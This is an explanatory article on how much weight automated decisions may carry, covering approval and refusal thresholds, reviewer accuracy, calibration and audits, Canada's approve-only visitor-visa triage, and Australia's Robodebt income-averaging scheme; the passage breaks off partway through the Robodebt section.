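# How much weight an automated decision may carry: when a program's output is enough, when a person must weigh it, and when it is barred

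## Three ways to treat a program's output, and how to choose between them

Automated decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions about people, or to help officials and employees make them. Governments use such programs to process visa applications and welfare claims, insurers use them to approve or question treatment, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as an income limit. Others compute a score from patterns in past cases, and some newer ones rely on language models. Whatever the technique, an organisation has to choose whether to let the output take effect by itself, pass it to a person who decides, or forbid its use for that decision.

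When a tenant claims housing benefit, a program might compare the stated income and rent with official records and compute a probability that the claim is valid. If the office pays the claim without a caseworker looking at it, the output is *sufficient*, meaning that it takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. If a caseworker sees the probability, reads the file and then approves or refuses the claim, the output is *advisory*. The caseworker may depart from the output, which is called an override. The office may also treat an output as *excluded*, either by banning a use of it or by withholding it. A ban might forbid refusing a claim because a program infers from shopping data that the tenant has a partner at home. The office might withhold the probability from the file when the tenant appeals, so that a second caseworker looks at the claim afresh.

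Each of these three treatments is a tier. A tier applies to a class of decisions rather than to a program, so the output of one housing-benefit program may be sufficient for approvals, advisory for refusals and excluded on appeal. Canada splits approvals from refusals in roughly this way for visitor visas. The tier in practice may differ from the tier on paper. A caseworker who clicks "confirm" on every output without examining the file (rubber-stamping) has made advisory output sufficient, though nobody decided that it should be.

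Engineers were grading automation before most of these systems existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels, from an operator who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. Around the middle of the scale, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves. One level up, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. In a benefit office, output is advisory at the first of these levels and sufficient at the second, because under a veto rule it takes effect even if the caseworker does nothing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action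 and carrying it out. A benefit program can therefore collect and compare records with no human help while a caseworker still makes the choice.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. One such change is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, despite contrary evidence. A caseworker with this bias approves a claim marked "valid" although the rent on the lease contradicts the form, or overlooks undeclared income because the program raised no flag. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, treats this over-reliance as misuse of automation. It also describes the opposite failure, disuse, in which operators neglect a system, commonly because it has raised too many false alarms.

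Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that a human reviewer is a safeguard at all. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites Ben Green's argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require, so the policies end up legitimising faulty programs. Green would move the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. How often reviewers catch errors has to be measured by experiment, and the choice of tier depends heavily on the result, as the arithmetic below shows.

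### What decides the tier

Most schemes start from the harm that a wrong output can do. Kandikatla and Radeljić match the form of oversight to the level of risk. For a low-risk system, a person monitors the work and steps in when something looks wrong. When the risk is medium or high, a person takes part in the decisions. Their low-risk example is processing reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials, where the program handles most reports and passes on those it cannot code. Whether the harm can be reversed matters as well as its size, since an office can recover an overpaid month of rent, though with some difficulty, but cannot undo an eviction.

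The choice also depends on which kind of error does more harm. For a benefit office, a wrong refusal is usually worse than a wrong approval, while the reverse is true for someone screening entrants to a secure laboratory. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows how much this can change the confidence a single system needs before it acts. In its example, a robot must execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 3 to attempting an impossible one and 1 to asking a needless question. If the only worry is that the instruction may be impossible, the robot should act once the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds two thirds. If the worry is that it may be unsafe, the threshold rises to about 0.95. Derner says the penalties express a preference and are not estimates. A benefit office's penalties would also be preferences,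 and someone would have to take responsibility for them.

Some decisions call for discretion, such as whether a tenant left a job "for good reason." Arithmetic can't settle that the way it settles whether the tenant's income is below the limit. Legislators who write such words into a statute presumably want a person to hear the reason, though a program can still gather the dates and letters.

The choice also depends on measured accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the program *on those cases*. The paper tested a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. On the days sent for review, a reviewer would have had to be right about 93% of the time to match the program. To make this comparison,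 an office needs to measure its caseworkers' errors as well as its program's, and it has often measured only one of the two.

A caseworker may still be worth having if he or she can get information that the program lacks, for example by telephoning the landlord or reading a handwritten letter. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives when this information makes the decision more accurate. A person who combined it with the program's output in the statistically ideal way would always improve on the program alone. But real people tend to count overlapping evidence twice, as if it were independent. Once the model includes that mistake, a program above a certain level of accuracy does better alone than a person does with its help. If the two have nearly the same information, the program needs only to be more accurate than the unaided person. The result is a theorem about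 average error and leaves out evictions and appeals, but it suggests that a caseworker who sees only the fields the program has already processed is a weak safeguard.

The last factor is whether the person affected can contest the decision. A wrong refusal does less harm to a tenant who learns of it promptly, with reasons, and can reach someone with the power to reverse it before the rent is due. A working appeal route can therefore justify a lighter check beforehand. However, it helps only those who use it, and a tenant who cannot understand the refusal letter may well not appeal.

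### The two-threshold rule

We can express most of these criteria as numbers. Let p be the probability that a claim is valid. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a wrong approval, 1,000 to a wrong refusal and 10 to a review. Only the ratios between these losses matter.

Automatic approval is wrong when the claim is invalid, so its expected cost is 100 × (1 − p). Automatic refusal is wrong when the claim is valid, so its expected cost is 1,000 × p. Review by a caseworker who makes no errors costs 10 whatever p is. Automatic approval is cheaper than review when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 10, so when p is above 0.90. Automatic refusal is cheaper than review when 1,000 × p is less than 10, so when p is below 0.01. The office should send claims with p between 0.01 and 0.90 to a caseworker.

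The reasoning goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine leaves the character unidentified. The better-known 1970 version sets the cost of any error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes: accept if the probability of the positive class is above 1 − c, refuse if it is below c, and defer in between. If a review costs the benefit office 10 and either kind of error costs it 100, c is 0.1 and the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.10. Making a wrong refusal ten times as costly lowers the bottom threshold to 0.01 but doesn't change the top one, because with a perfect reviewer each threshold depends only on the review cost and the cost of the error it guards against.

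Other fields arrived at the same structure. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The test corresponds to human review, and the thresholds account for its errors and risks. Machine-learning researchers took longer to stop assuming a perfect reviewer. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) replaced Chow's constant with the actual error of the person who receives the case, and showed that the two approaches are equivalent only if that person's expected error is the same on every case.

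Now suppose the caseworker can make mistakes. The program provisionally approves or refuses each claim, whichever has the lower expected cost, and the caseworker corrects only a share of the wrong outputs, called the error-catching rate. At a rate of one half, reviewing a provisional approval still costs 10 but saves only 50 × (1 − p), half of the expected loss. Review is worthwhile while that saving exceeds 10, so the approval threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.80. The refusal threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.02 by the same argument.

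If the caseworker catches only one error in ten, review is no longer worth its price at any p. Review can save the most on claims where automatic approval and automatic refusal have the same expected cost. This happens at p = 1/11 (about 0.09), where either has an expected cost of about 91. Review would save a tenth of that, about 9, which is less than its price. With these costs, review breaks even on such claims when the caseworker catches 11% of errors.

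| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Refuse automatically | Send to review | Approve automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | p below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.90 | p above 0.90 |
| Half | p below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.80 | p above 0.80 |
| One in ten | p below 0.09 | never | p above 0.09 |

The bottom row shows that a reviewer of this quality is not worth paying for. It does not show that the program is good enough to run alone. An office that followed it would approve claims with a nine-in-ten chance of being invalid, because refusing them would cost even more. A better reviewer might be worth paying for. Suppose a caseworker who works through the papers without seeing the program's output costs 30 and makes no errors. That review is worth its cost for every claim to which the program gives a probability between 0.03 and 0.70, although it costs three times as much as the quick review, which was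 never worth paying for. The office still uses the program's probability to select claims for review but leaves it out of the caseworker's file.

All of these figures generously assume that reviewers do not spoil correct outputs. Yu and colleagues instead assume a reviewer who errs at a fixed rate, whatever the program's output. With such a reviewer, right 95% of the time, the benefit office's approval threshold falls from 0.90 to about 0.59. At p = 0.90, 90 of every 100 claims are valid, and the reviewer wrongly refuses four or five of them at a cost of 1,000 each. The reviewer also stops nine or ten invalid claims, but these would have cost only 100 each, so even a reviewer this accurate does more harm than good.

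The rule also helps an office decide which claims its scarce reviewers should check. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, point out that an office that only wants as many correct decisions as possible should review the claims closest to 0.5. When errors have unequal costs, the best claims to review are no longer those closest to 0.5. In the benefit example, a perfect review saves 40, after its own cost, on a claim at 0.5, but about 81 on a claim at 0.09, which at first looks safe to refuse. In Muric and Minton's simulations, each further batch of reviews also added less than the one before.

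### Why p must be calibrated

The thresholds are reliable only if p is calibrated. For example, about 95 in 100 of the claims to which the program assigns 0.95 should be valid. If only 80 in 100 are, approving the group automatically costs 20 per claim instead of the expected 5, and a perfect review at 10 would have been cheaper. Errors at the bottom of the scale are worse. If 3 in 100 of the claims to which the program assigns 0.005 are valid, each automatic refusal has an expected cost of 30 instead of 5.

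Ranking cases more accurately by their risk of error does not guarantee better decisions. In the river study, Yu and colleagues compared the program's plain confidence with a more elaborate estimate of its risk of error. The elaborate estimate ranked errors slightly better (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is perfect), but decisions based on it led to a higher loss per day (0.567 against 0.416). A missed warm day counted 100 times as heavily as a review, so the estimate had to be accurate near a 1% risk, and it was trained on only 1,195 rows of data. A benefit office with a refusal threshold of 0.01 would face the same difficulty.

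Every real score is an estimate, so Chow's rule may not be optimal in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) likewise calls the rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data. An office can use the rule to choose a starting threshold, but then has to check the results at that threshold.

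It is easy to skip checking whether a program's probabilities are accurate. Muric and Minton applied their method to a working system that matches duplicate records, and calculated that it would score above 0.985 on a standard accuracy measure with a person reviewing under 3% of pairs. They acknowledge that they had no correct answers for that batch, so the calculated score is reliable only if the program's probabilities are accurate.

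Language models complicate this because they often give no usable probability. One remedy is to ask the model the same question ten times and count the answers. Derner tried this with small models and found that the ten answers were often unanimous, which left almost no range of scores in which to set a threshold. In two of six model configurations, a rule based on the vote alone never let the robot execute a clear instruction. Combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and calibrating the result on known cases, removed the problem.

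### Random audits of automated cases

A program's calibration can also worsen over time. Rents rise, a form changes, applicants learn which answers go through, and a program that was accurate in spring may be inaccurate by autumn. The office may not find out from its ordinary records. Tenants seldom report receiving money they were not owed. Wrongly refused tenants may appeal, but those who appeal are not typical of those who were refused. Caseworkers establish the truth about the claims they review, but those claims fall between the thresholds and reveal little about the claims outside them. The remedy is to have a person also decide a random sample of the automated cases.

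Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds a procedure on this idea for payment fraud, where a firm approves a payment, sends it to an analyst or blocks it. The firm uses the score only to identify a range of payments that it might handle automatically. It may automate that range if recent random audits put the range's error rate below a set limit. Otherwise, analysts continue to review those payments. Deng also proves that some assumption about how cases change over time is unavoidable. Audit results arrive late, and without a limit on how far today's cases may differ from those already checked, the same records are compatible with error rates of both 0% and 100%.

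Deng gives a formula for the number of audits needed in the best case, in which the auditors find no errors. At 95% confidence, and assuming nothing has changed since the audits, the benefit office needs 29 clean audits to show that fewer than one automatic approval in ten is wrong, and 299 to show that fewer than one automatic refusal in a hundred is wrong. An office needs more evidence before it may stop checking decisions where errors are more harmful.

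One of Deng's examples uses e-commerce data with simulated audits. The firm had audited 6,643 payments, on average 15 days old, and found 85 errors. That put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.9%, just under the 2% limit, so automatic approval was allowed. The evidence did not support automatic blocking. In the next period the program approved 2,777 payments, while analysts decided 490 and audited 308 of the automatic approvals. The true error rate among all the automatic approvals, known only afterwards, was about 1.5%.

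Audits take up staff time that automation was supposed to free, but auditing too few cases can increase the total number that people must review. In the same data, auditing 5% of cases left people reviewing 27.0% of all payments, audits included. At an audit rate of 10%, the total fell to 23.2%, because better evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, it rose to 37.6%. Older evidence also supports less automation if the error rate may have changed since it was collected. With no allowance for change, the firm could automate 84.4% of payments. If it assumed that the error rate might worsen each day by 1% of the permitted limit, the share fell to 53.0%, and at 2.5% of the limit, it fell to 5.4%.

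An audit is a review, so automation bias can distort it. An auditor who sees the program's output and catches half of its errors will report half of the true error rate, and the office will conclude that its thresholds are safe. The office should therefore withhold the output until the auditor has decided the case.

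## Canada's visitor visas: automatic approval, human refusal

Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has set rules for Canada's federal departments on which decisions a program may make alone. It applies to any program that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a program that only gives an officer a score or a summary. The directive exempts plain calculations and fixed legal criteria such as a minimum age, although a plain calculation did great harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

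Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses all three tiers for visitor visas. A program can find an applicant eligible, and that finding takes effect without an officer's assessment. Officers judge the applications the program does not clear. No program may refuse an applicant or recommend refusal.

### From a questionnaire to an impact level

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, when it starts to design a system and again before launch. The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, with 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, income and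 the environment, including how long those effects last and whether they are reversible.

A department can earn up to 75 points on a separate scale for safeguards such as consultations, audit trails and an appeal route. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
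|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The program |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The program |
| III | 51–75% | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | Only a person |

The last column follows the directive as it stood after April 2023. Under that version, the department's most senior official must also approve a Level III system before it runs, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. At least one qualified expert must review a Level II system, and at least two must review a Level IV system.

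The government amended the directive again on June 24, 2025, after its fourth review. The rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at Levels I and II, very probably survived. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes changes to transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but mentions no change to who makes the decision. The draft for that review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper from November 2026, still gives it as the rule for the two highest levels, though it cites the 2023 version of the directive.

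The 2024 draft would also have made the human role more demanding. The 2023 rule requires "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision, so an officer who signed whatever a program proposed would arguably have met it. The draft would have required people to review the program's outputs for accuracy and appropriateness at Levels III and IV, and departments to record overrides at every level and use the records to find faults.

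The scoring can give odd results because a system's level depends heavily on its technology and data as well as on the harm it could do. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36% of the points available. If it scored zero on everything else, which no real system would, it would be at Level II, and the program could make irreversible decisions alone.

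The deduction for safeguards can also move a system from Level III to Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. The 15% deduction lowers it to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The deduction makes some sense for a good appeal route, but a department can earn many of the safeguard points through consultation and record-keeping, which don't catch a wrong decision before it takes effect.

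A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk, not knowing the answer lowers the score.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a retired nurse in Nairobi applies online to visit her daughter in Halifax for a month. IRCC must decide whether she is eligible, which includes whether she is likely to leave Canada at the end of her stay. It must also decide whether she is admissible, which depends on security and criminal checks.

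Her application first goes through a program that IRCC began using in 2018 as a pilot for online applications from China. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020), the program uses only the application form and records that the department already holds. In January 2022, IRCC extended it to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The program now has three models: one for China, one for India and one for all other countries.

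The models are decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. IRCC keeps its actual questions secret to deter fraud, but the first question for the nurse might be whether Canada has approved her for a visit in the past ten years. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives such an approval as an example of what makes an application simple. If the answer is yes, the next question might be whether anything in her earlier file counts against her. The answers place her application in a group with similar past ones, and the share of those that officers approved indicates how likely an officer would be to approve hers.

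Some of these rules come from machine learning on past decisions, and officers write others from experience. Lawyers, policy staff, migration officers and data analysts review all of the rules before use, and the program cannot adopt new ones on its own.

IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the next steps using the example of the visitor record, a document for people already in Canada. The tool identifies applications that may not need a full review and sorts them by complexity. It approves eligibility for the routine ones and sends the complex ones to officers. The visa program divides the work the same way.

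If the program finds the nurse eligible, an officer checks her security and criminal record and makes the final decision. The officer can still overturn the eligibility finding, for instance if the checks reveal something relevant. Otherwise, the program's output is enough to settle eligibility, and she receives her visa without any person having assessed whether she is likely to go home.

Suppose the nurse's brother applies too. He has never travelled abroad, and the program does not clear him. An officer reads his file and decides on both eligibility and admissibility. The program may have grouped his application with similar ones so that it reaches an officer with the right expertise. It may also have added notes that summarise basic information. The notes are advisory, and the officer gets no recommendation.

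IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two schemes in which a program can approve an application without an officer: the electronic travel authorization and a temporary measure for Ukrainians. Officers wrote all the rules for both. Where machine learning supplied some of the rules, the program decides only eligibility and an officer decides the rest. IRCC appears to leave more of the decision to a program when people wrote all its rules.

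IRCC told the committee in 2022 that it could assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster with the system. That figure covers only one step, for the easiest applications. The brother benefits only if officers spend the time they save on files like his.

IRCC is vaguer about approval rates. For visitor records, it says that officers still approve the majority of applications that the tool does not clear, which could mean 55% or 95%. Approval rates for each group of visa applicants, before and after the program began, would show much more about its effect.

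### Why only an officer may refuse

The ban on automatic refusals is IRCC's own policy. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, puts visitor-visa triage at impact Level II, where the directive lets a program decide without direct human involvement. The directive's rule on human involvement is the same for approvals and refusals. The immigration statute also permits electronic systems to make decisions. IRCC could therefore probably allow some automatic refusals without any change to the directive or the statute, as long as the system stayed at Level II.

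IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, calls the department's automation "facilitative" and says it is there to approve straightforward cases. This is approve-only automation, and some governments hold health insurers to the same limit. A practical advantage is that if the program fails to clear an eligible applicant, an officer still reads the file, and the applicant only loses some time. If the program could refuse her, nobody would review a mistaken refusal unless she reapplied or challenged it from abroad.

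In terms of the two-threshold rule, IRCC has set the refusal threshold at zero, so an officer must read even the applications least likely to succeed. The department has chosen to accept that officers will spend time on hopeless applications.

Another reason to leave refusals to officers is the kind of judgement they require. Officers commonly refuse a visa because they are "not satisfied" that the visitor will leave. A program cannot look up whether someone will leave. Its rules come from officers' past decisions, so it can only predict what officers would decide. If officers have been too harsh on some group of applicants, a program that refused people would repeat that harshness at scale. Allowing the program only to approve applications limits this problem but does not remove it, because the same group would get fewer automatic approvals and wait longer.

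IRCC checks the program's approvals by sending officers a certain percentage of the applications that the program would have cleared, for full review. This resembles the random audit of automated cases in the previous section, but it only measures whether officers agree with the program, not whether either is right about who will leave Canada.

Automating only approvals also does not improve the refusals that people make. IRCC's officers use Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows a condensed view of each application. Immigration lawyers have objected that officers relied on these views and used standard refusal wording that seemed unconnected to the evidence. IRCC replies that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. That may be true, but an officer can still reject an application after a very brief look. A friend of one refused applicant wrote on Reddit that the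 applicant wanted only to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. According to the post, the applicant had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the refusal letter cited insufficient finances.

IRCC also bars staff from using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. The briefing that describes this ban lists "creating summaries" among the department's uses of generative AI, but doesn't specify what staff summarise. If they summarise applicants' files, the ban will be hard to maintain, because an officer who reads a summary instead of the file has used the AI's output to decide.

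### What the deciding officers do not see

Officers who assess visitor visas do not see the triage rules or the program's analysis of the application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, reports that IRCC made this commitment in its published impact assessment. Withholding this information protects the officer's independence, because an officer who read that the nurse's brother had, say, a 40% chance of approval might look for reasons to refuse him.

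It also protects the program, which learns from officers' decisions. If officers leaned towards its predictions, each new version would learn partly from the previous version's output, and the program would agree with officers more often even if neither was becoming more accurate.

The separation is incomplete for applications the program clears. The officer who checks the nurse's admissibility knows that the program has already found her eligible, and may not be inclined to reconsider that finding. Records of how often officers overturn these findings would show whether they review them. IRCC's assessment describes a log of overrides, but Das and colleagues note that the department withholds many of its testing and oversight records from the public.

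IRCC keeps automated analysis more separate from officers' decisions when it looks for fraud. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool (ITAT), launched in 2023, uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that someone misused the immigration system, for example with forged documents. The department then uses these patterns to select new applications for further checks. It does not share ITAT's outputs directly with the officers who decide those applications, and the tool does not automatically flag files.

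IRCC says that a "two-step" process guards against officers refusing an application simply because a program flagged it, but it does not describe the two steps in its briefing. Its list of tools places ITAT in risk assessment units, which suggests that staff there follow up a pattern and pass what they find to the deciding officer. If they phone a bank and learn that a letter is forged, the officer has proper evidence and doesn't need to know that a program prompted the call.

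Under this arrangement, information can still reach the officer indirectly. If the bank confirms that the letter is genuine, the officer may see that someone thought it worth checking, and IRCC's promise covers only direct sharing. The patterns may also be skewed, because they come from confirmed fraud, and officers confirm fraud only where they look for it. A region that was checked often in the past will supply more of the known cases and may be checked more in the future.

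The directive may not cover all of this sorting. IRCC lists its study-permit triage, which runs on rules that officers wrote, as needing no impact assessment, on the grounds that such tools neither make nor recommend a decision. But under the government's guide, a system is within scope if it supports a decision at any point and relies on criteria that people developed through experience and judgement. Age may explain the difference for some tools, since the directive applies only to systems that departments built, bought or significantly changed after April 2020. Still, exempting sorting because it stops short of a recommendation makes little sense if it can influence an officer.

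### The 2018 peer review

The National Research Council, the federal research agency, reviewed the visa program in 2018. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) includes the council's report and acknowledges that the report does not cover everything in the directive, which came into force a year after the review. The models were also updated and expanded in January 2022, after the review.

Das and colleagues report that the reviewers described the overall approach as "excellent, simple and clear" and praised the decision tree for its transparency. The reviewers endorsed retraining the models every three months and recommended trying more complex techniques, such as neural networks and random forests (which combine the predictions of many trees). IRCC kept the single tree because its staff can explain how the tree reaches a result. The single tree may be less accurate, and because the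 program can only approve applications, lower accuracy probably means more files for officers to read.

Refusals were a fairly small share of the past cases. If officers approved 90% of applications, a program that always predicted approval would be right 90% of the time but useless for sorting. According to the review, IRCC's analysts dealt with this by under-sampling, which means leaving some of the common cases out of the training data so that the rare ones carry more weight. This affects how far anyone can trust the program's probabilities.

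Under-sampling distorts the probabilities unless someone corrects for it. Suppose the analysts keep only one in nine approvals, so that approvals and refusals are equal in number. In a group where officers approved 95 of every 100 applications, the training data would contain about 10.6 approvals for every 5 refusals, and the program would estimate the chance of approval at 68%. In an approve-only system, this mistake sends too many files to officers. If IRCC had also allowed automatic refusals, the same mistake would have turned away eligible people.

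The council's praise is good evidence that the program was well built for its time. But the council looked mainly at the modelling, not at how officers decide, so its praise doesn't show whether officers weigh the files that the program leaves to them.

### What applicants could work out

To learn how the system looks from outside, Das and colleagues compared IRCC's impact assessment and the 2018 peer review with 3,227 posts collected in September 2025 from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics. Three topics dealt specifically with visitor visas, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts in them, about 5% of the total.

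The researchers found three gaps between the official account and the applicants' experience. The first is in knowledge of the rules. IRCC's assessment rates the algorithm as easy to interpret, which is true for the department, but applicants can't see the rules, so they ask each other how much money in the bank is enough and whether owning a house helps. IRCC has a good reason to keep the exact rules secret, since publishing them would show people how to get automatic approval. But it could explain a refusal more fully without publishing the rules, because an officer made the decision and should have reasons.

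Applicants also suspected that nationality and travel history affect their chances, while the official documents emphasise uniform treatment. They have some grounds for suspicion, since IRCC uses separate models for China and India and gives a recent approval, which first-time visitors cannot have, as an example of what makes a file simple.

IRCC's assessment rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and treats refusals as reversible. On Reddit, a pregnant woman wrote that IRCC had refused her parents' visas and that she needed them with her when the baby arrived in November. Her parents could apply again, but a visa the following spring would come too late. This is a fair criticism of how the questionnaire treats reversibility, because IRCC may be able to reverse a refusal but not its consequences.

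The study is much weaker as evidence about the program itself. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and the researchers do not treat them as typical. The data also lacked deleted posts. The woman's parents were refused by an officer rather than by the program. Above all, the posters did not know how the program had sorted their files. A long wait might have come from the triage, a shortage of officers or a surge in applications, and many people might have waited longer without the program.

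### Whether an uncleared file is already marked

An obvious objection to approve-only automation is that if the program clears the easy applications, an officer who receives a file for full review can infer that the program did not approve it, even though IRCC can hide the rules and the analysis.

An invented example shows how much that fact could reveal. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and officers working without any program would approve 800 and refuse 200. The program clears 400, all of whom the officers would have approved. The remaining 600 include all 200 people the officers would refuse, so an officer is correct to expect a higher refusal rate in that queue, 33% instead of 20%.

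The harm begins when the officer uses that expectation as extra evidence against an individual. The program may have left the nurse's brother in the queue because he has never travelled, which the officer can also see from the file. If the officer holds both his lack of travel and the program's failure to clear him against him, the same fact counts twice, which is the common mistake described in the previous section.

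IRCC replies that it trains officers not to refuse an application merely because a tool did not approve it. This training addresses the right error and goes further than the 2023 version of the directive, which required only documentation for a Level II system and made training courses compulsory from Level III. The 2024 draft would have required training suited to each person's role at every level. But the department offers no measure of whether its training works. Officers can accept the principle and still approach a difficult queue with more suspicion. They approve most of the visitor records that the tool did not clear, so they do not treat the queue as a list of refusals, but suspicion could still lead them to refuse some applications they would otherwise approve.

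IRCC could make an application's presence in the officers' queue less informative by adding more routine applications, as it already does when it diverts files for checking. In the example, diverting 10% of the 400 cleared applications would reduce the queue's refusal rate only from 33% to 31%. Diverting half would reduce it to 25% but require 200 more full reviews. A sample large enough to audit the program may therefore be much too small to keep officers from inferring which applications it did not clear.

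IRCC could also test for the effect in its own records. It began using the program for countries other than China and India in January 2022. Before then, officers' queues mixed simple and difficult applications, so an officer could infer nothing from a file's being there. IRCC could compare how often officers refused first-time applicants with similar finances and family ties before and after that date. Travel and visa policy also changed as the pandemic eased. If refusals rose when the program began, and other changes could not explain the rise, training would not have been enough to prevent the effect.

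## Australia's Robodebt: a calculation treated as proof

Canada's directive exempts plain calculations, but one of the worst failures of automated government was based on a simple division sum. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services used a program to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. In most cases the program's output was treated as enough to establish a debt, and no official decided whether the person owed anything.

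According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, worked out how this happened.

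### From a yearly total to a fortnightly debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the department, while employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, often as a single figure for the year. The program compared the two records. The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, starting with 2010–11.

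According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the program used income averaging if the recipient did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure. It divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, and claimed any excess as a debt.

Suppose a cook earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses his job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. He declares all of this correctly. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads that evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the cook appears to have earned A$13,000 while on benefit.

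This example assumes simplified rules, under which the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. If the cook had earned A$1,000 in a fortnight, he would have been entitled to only A$50. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty raises this to A$6,435, although he actually owes nothing.

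The arithmetic is right, but it is a mistake to infer someone's earnings in a particular fortnight from a yearly total. The table applies the same simplified rules to the cook and to three people who stay on benefit all year and declare no earnings.

| Actual earnings | Fortnights on benefit | True overpayment | Overpayment according to averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 in 13 fortnights, nothing in the rest (the cook) | 13 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
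| A$1,000 in every fortnight | 26 | A$11,700 | A$11,700 |
| A$2,000 in 13 fortnights, nothing in the rest | 26 | A$6,500 | A$11,700 |
| A$200 in 13 fortnights, nothing in the rest | 26 | A$650 | A$0 |

The first three people all earned A$26,000, but averaging gives the correct result only for the one with steady pay. The third person does owe money, but averaging nearly doubles the amount because a fortnight's benefit cannot fall below zero, however much someone earns. In the last row, averaging misses a real debt. People who claim benefits for part of a year usually had earnings that changed during that year, so the department used averaging on the group it suited least.

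The program would not have calculated a debt for the cook if his employer had entered the exact dates he worked, because it would have assigned A$2,000 to each of those 13 fortnights and nothing to the others. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

### The recipient's burden

Suppose the cook receives the department's letter, goes online and sees his employer's name and A$26,000 in earnings. Both are correct, so he confirms them. According to the Commission, people who did this got no warning that the program would then average the amount and might raise a debt. The cook's fortnightly reports were also true, but confirming the total online creates a debt.

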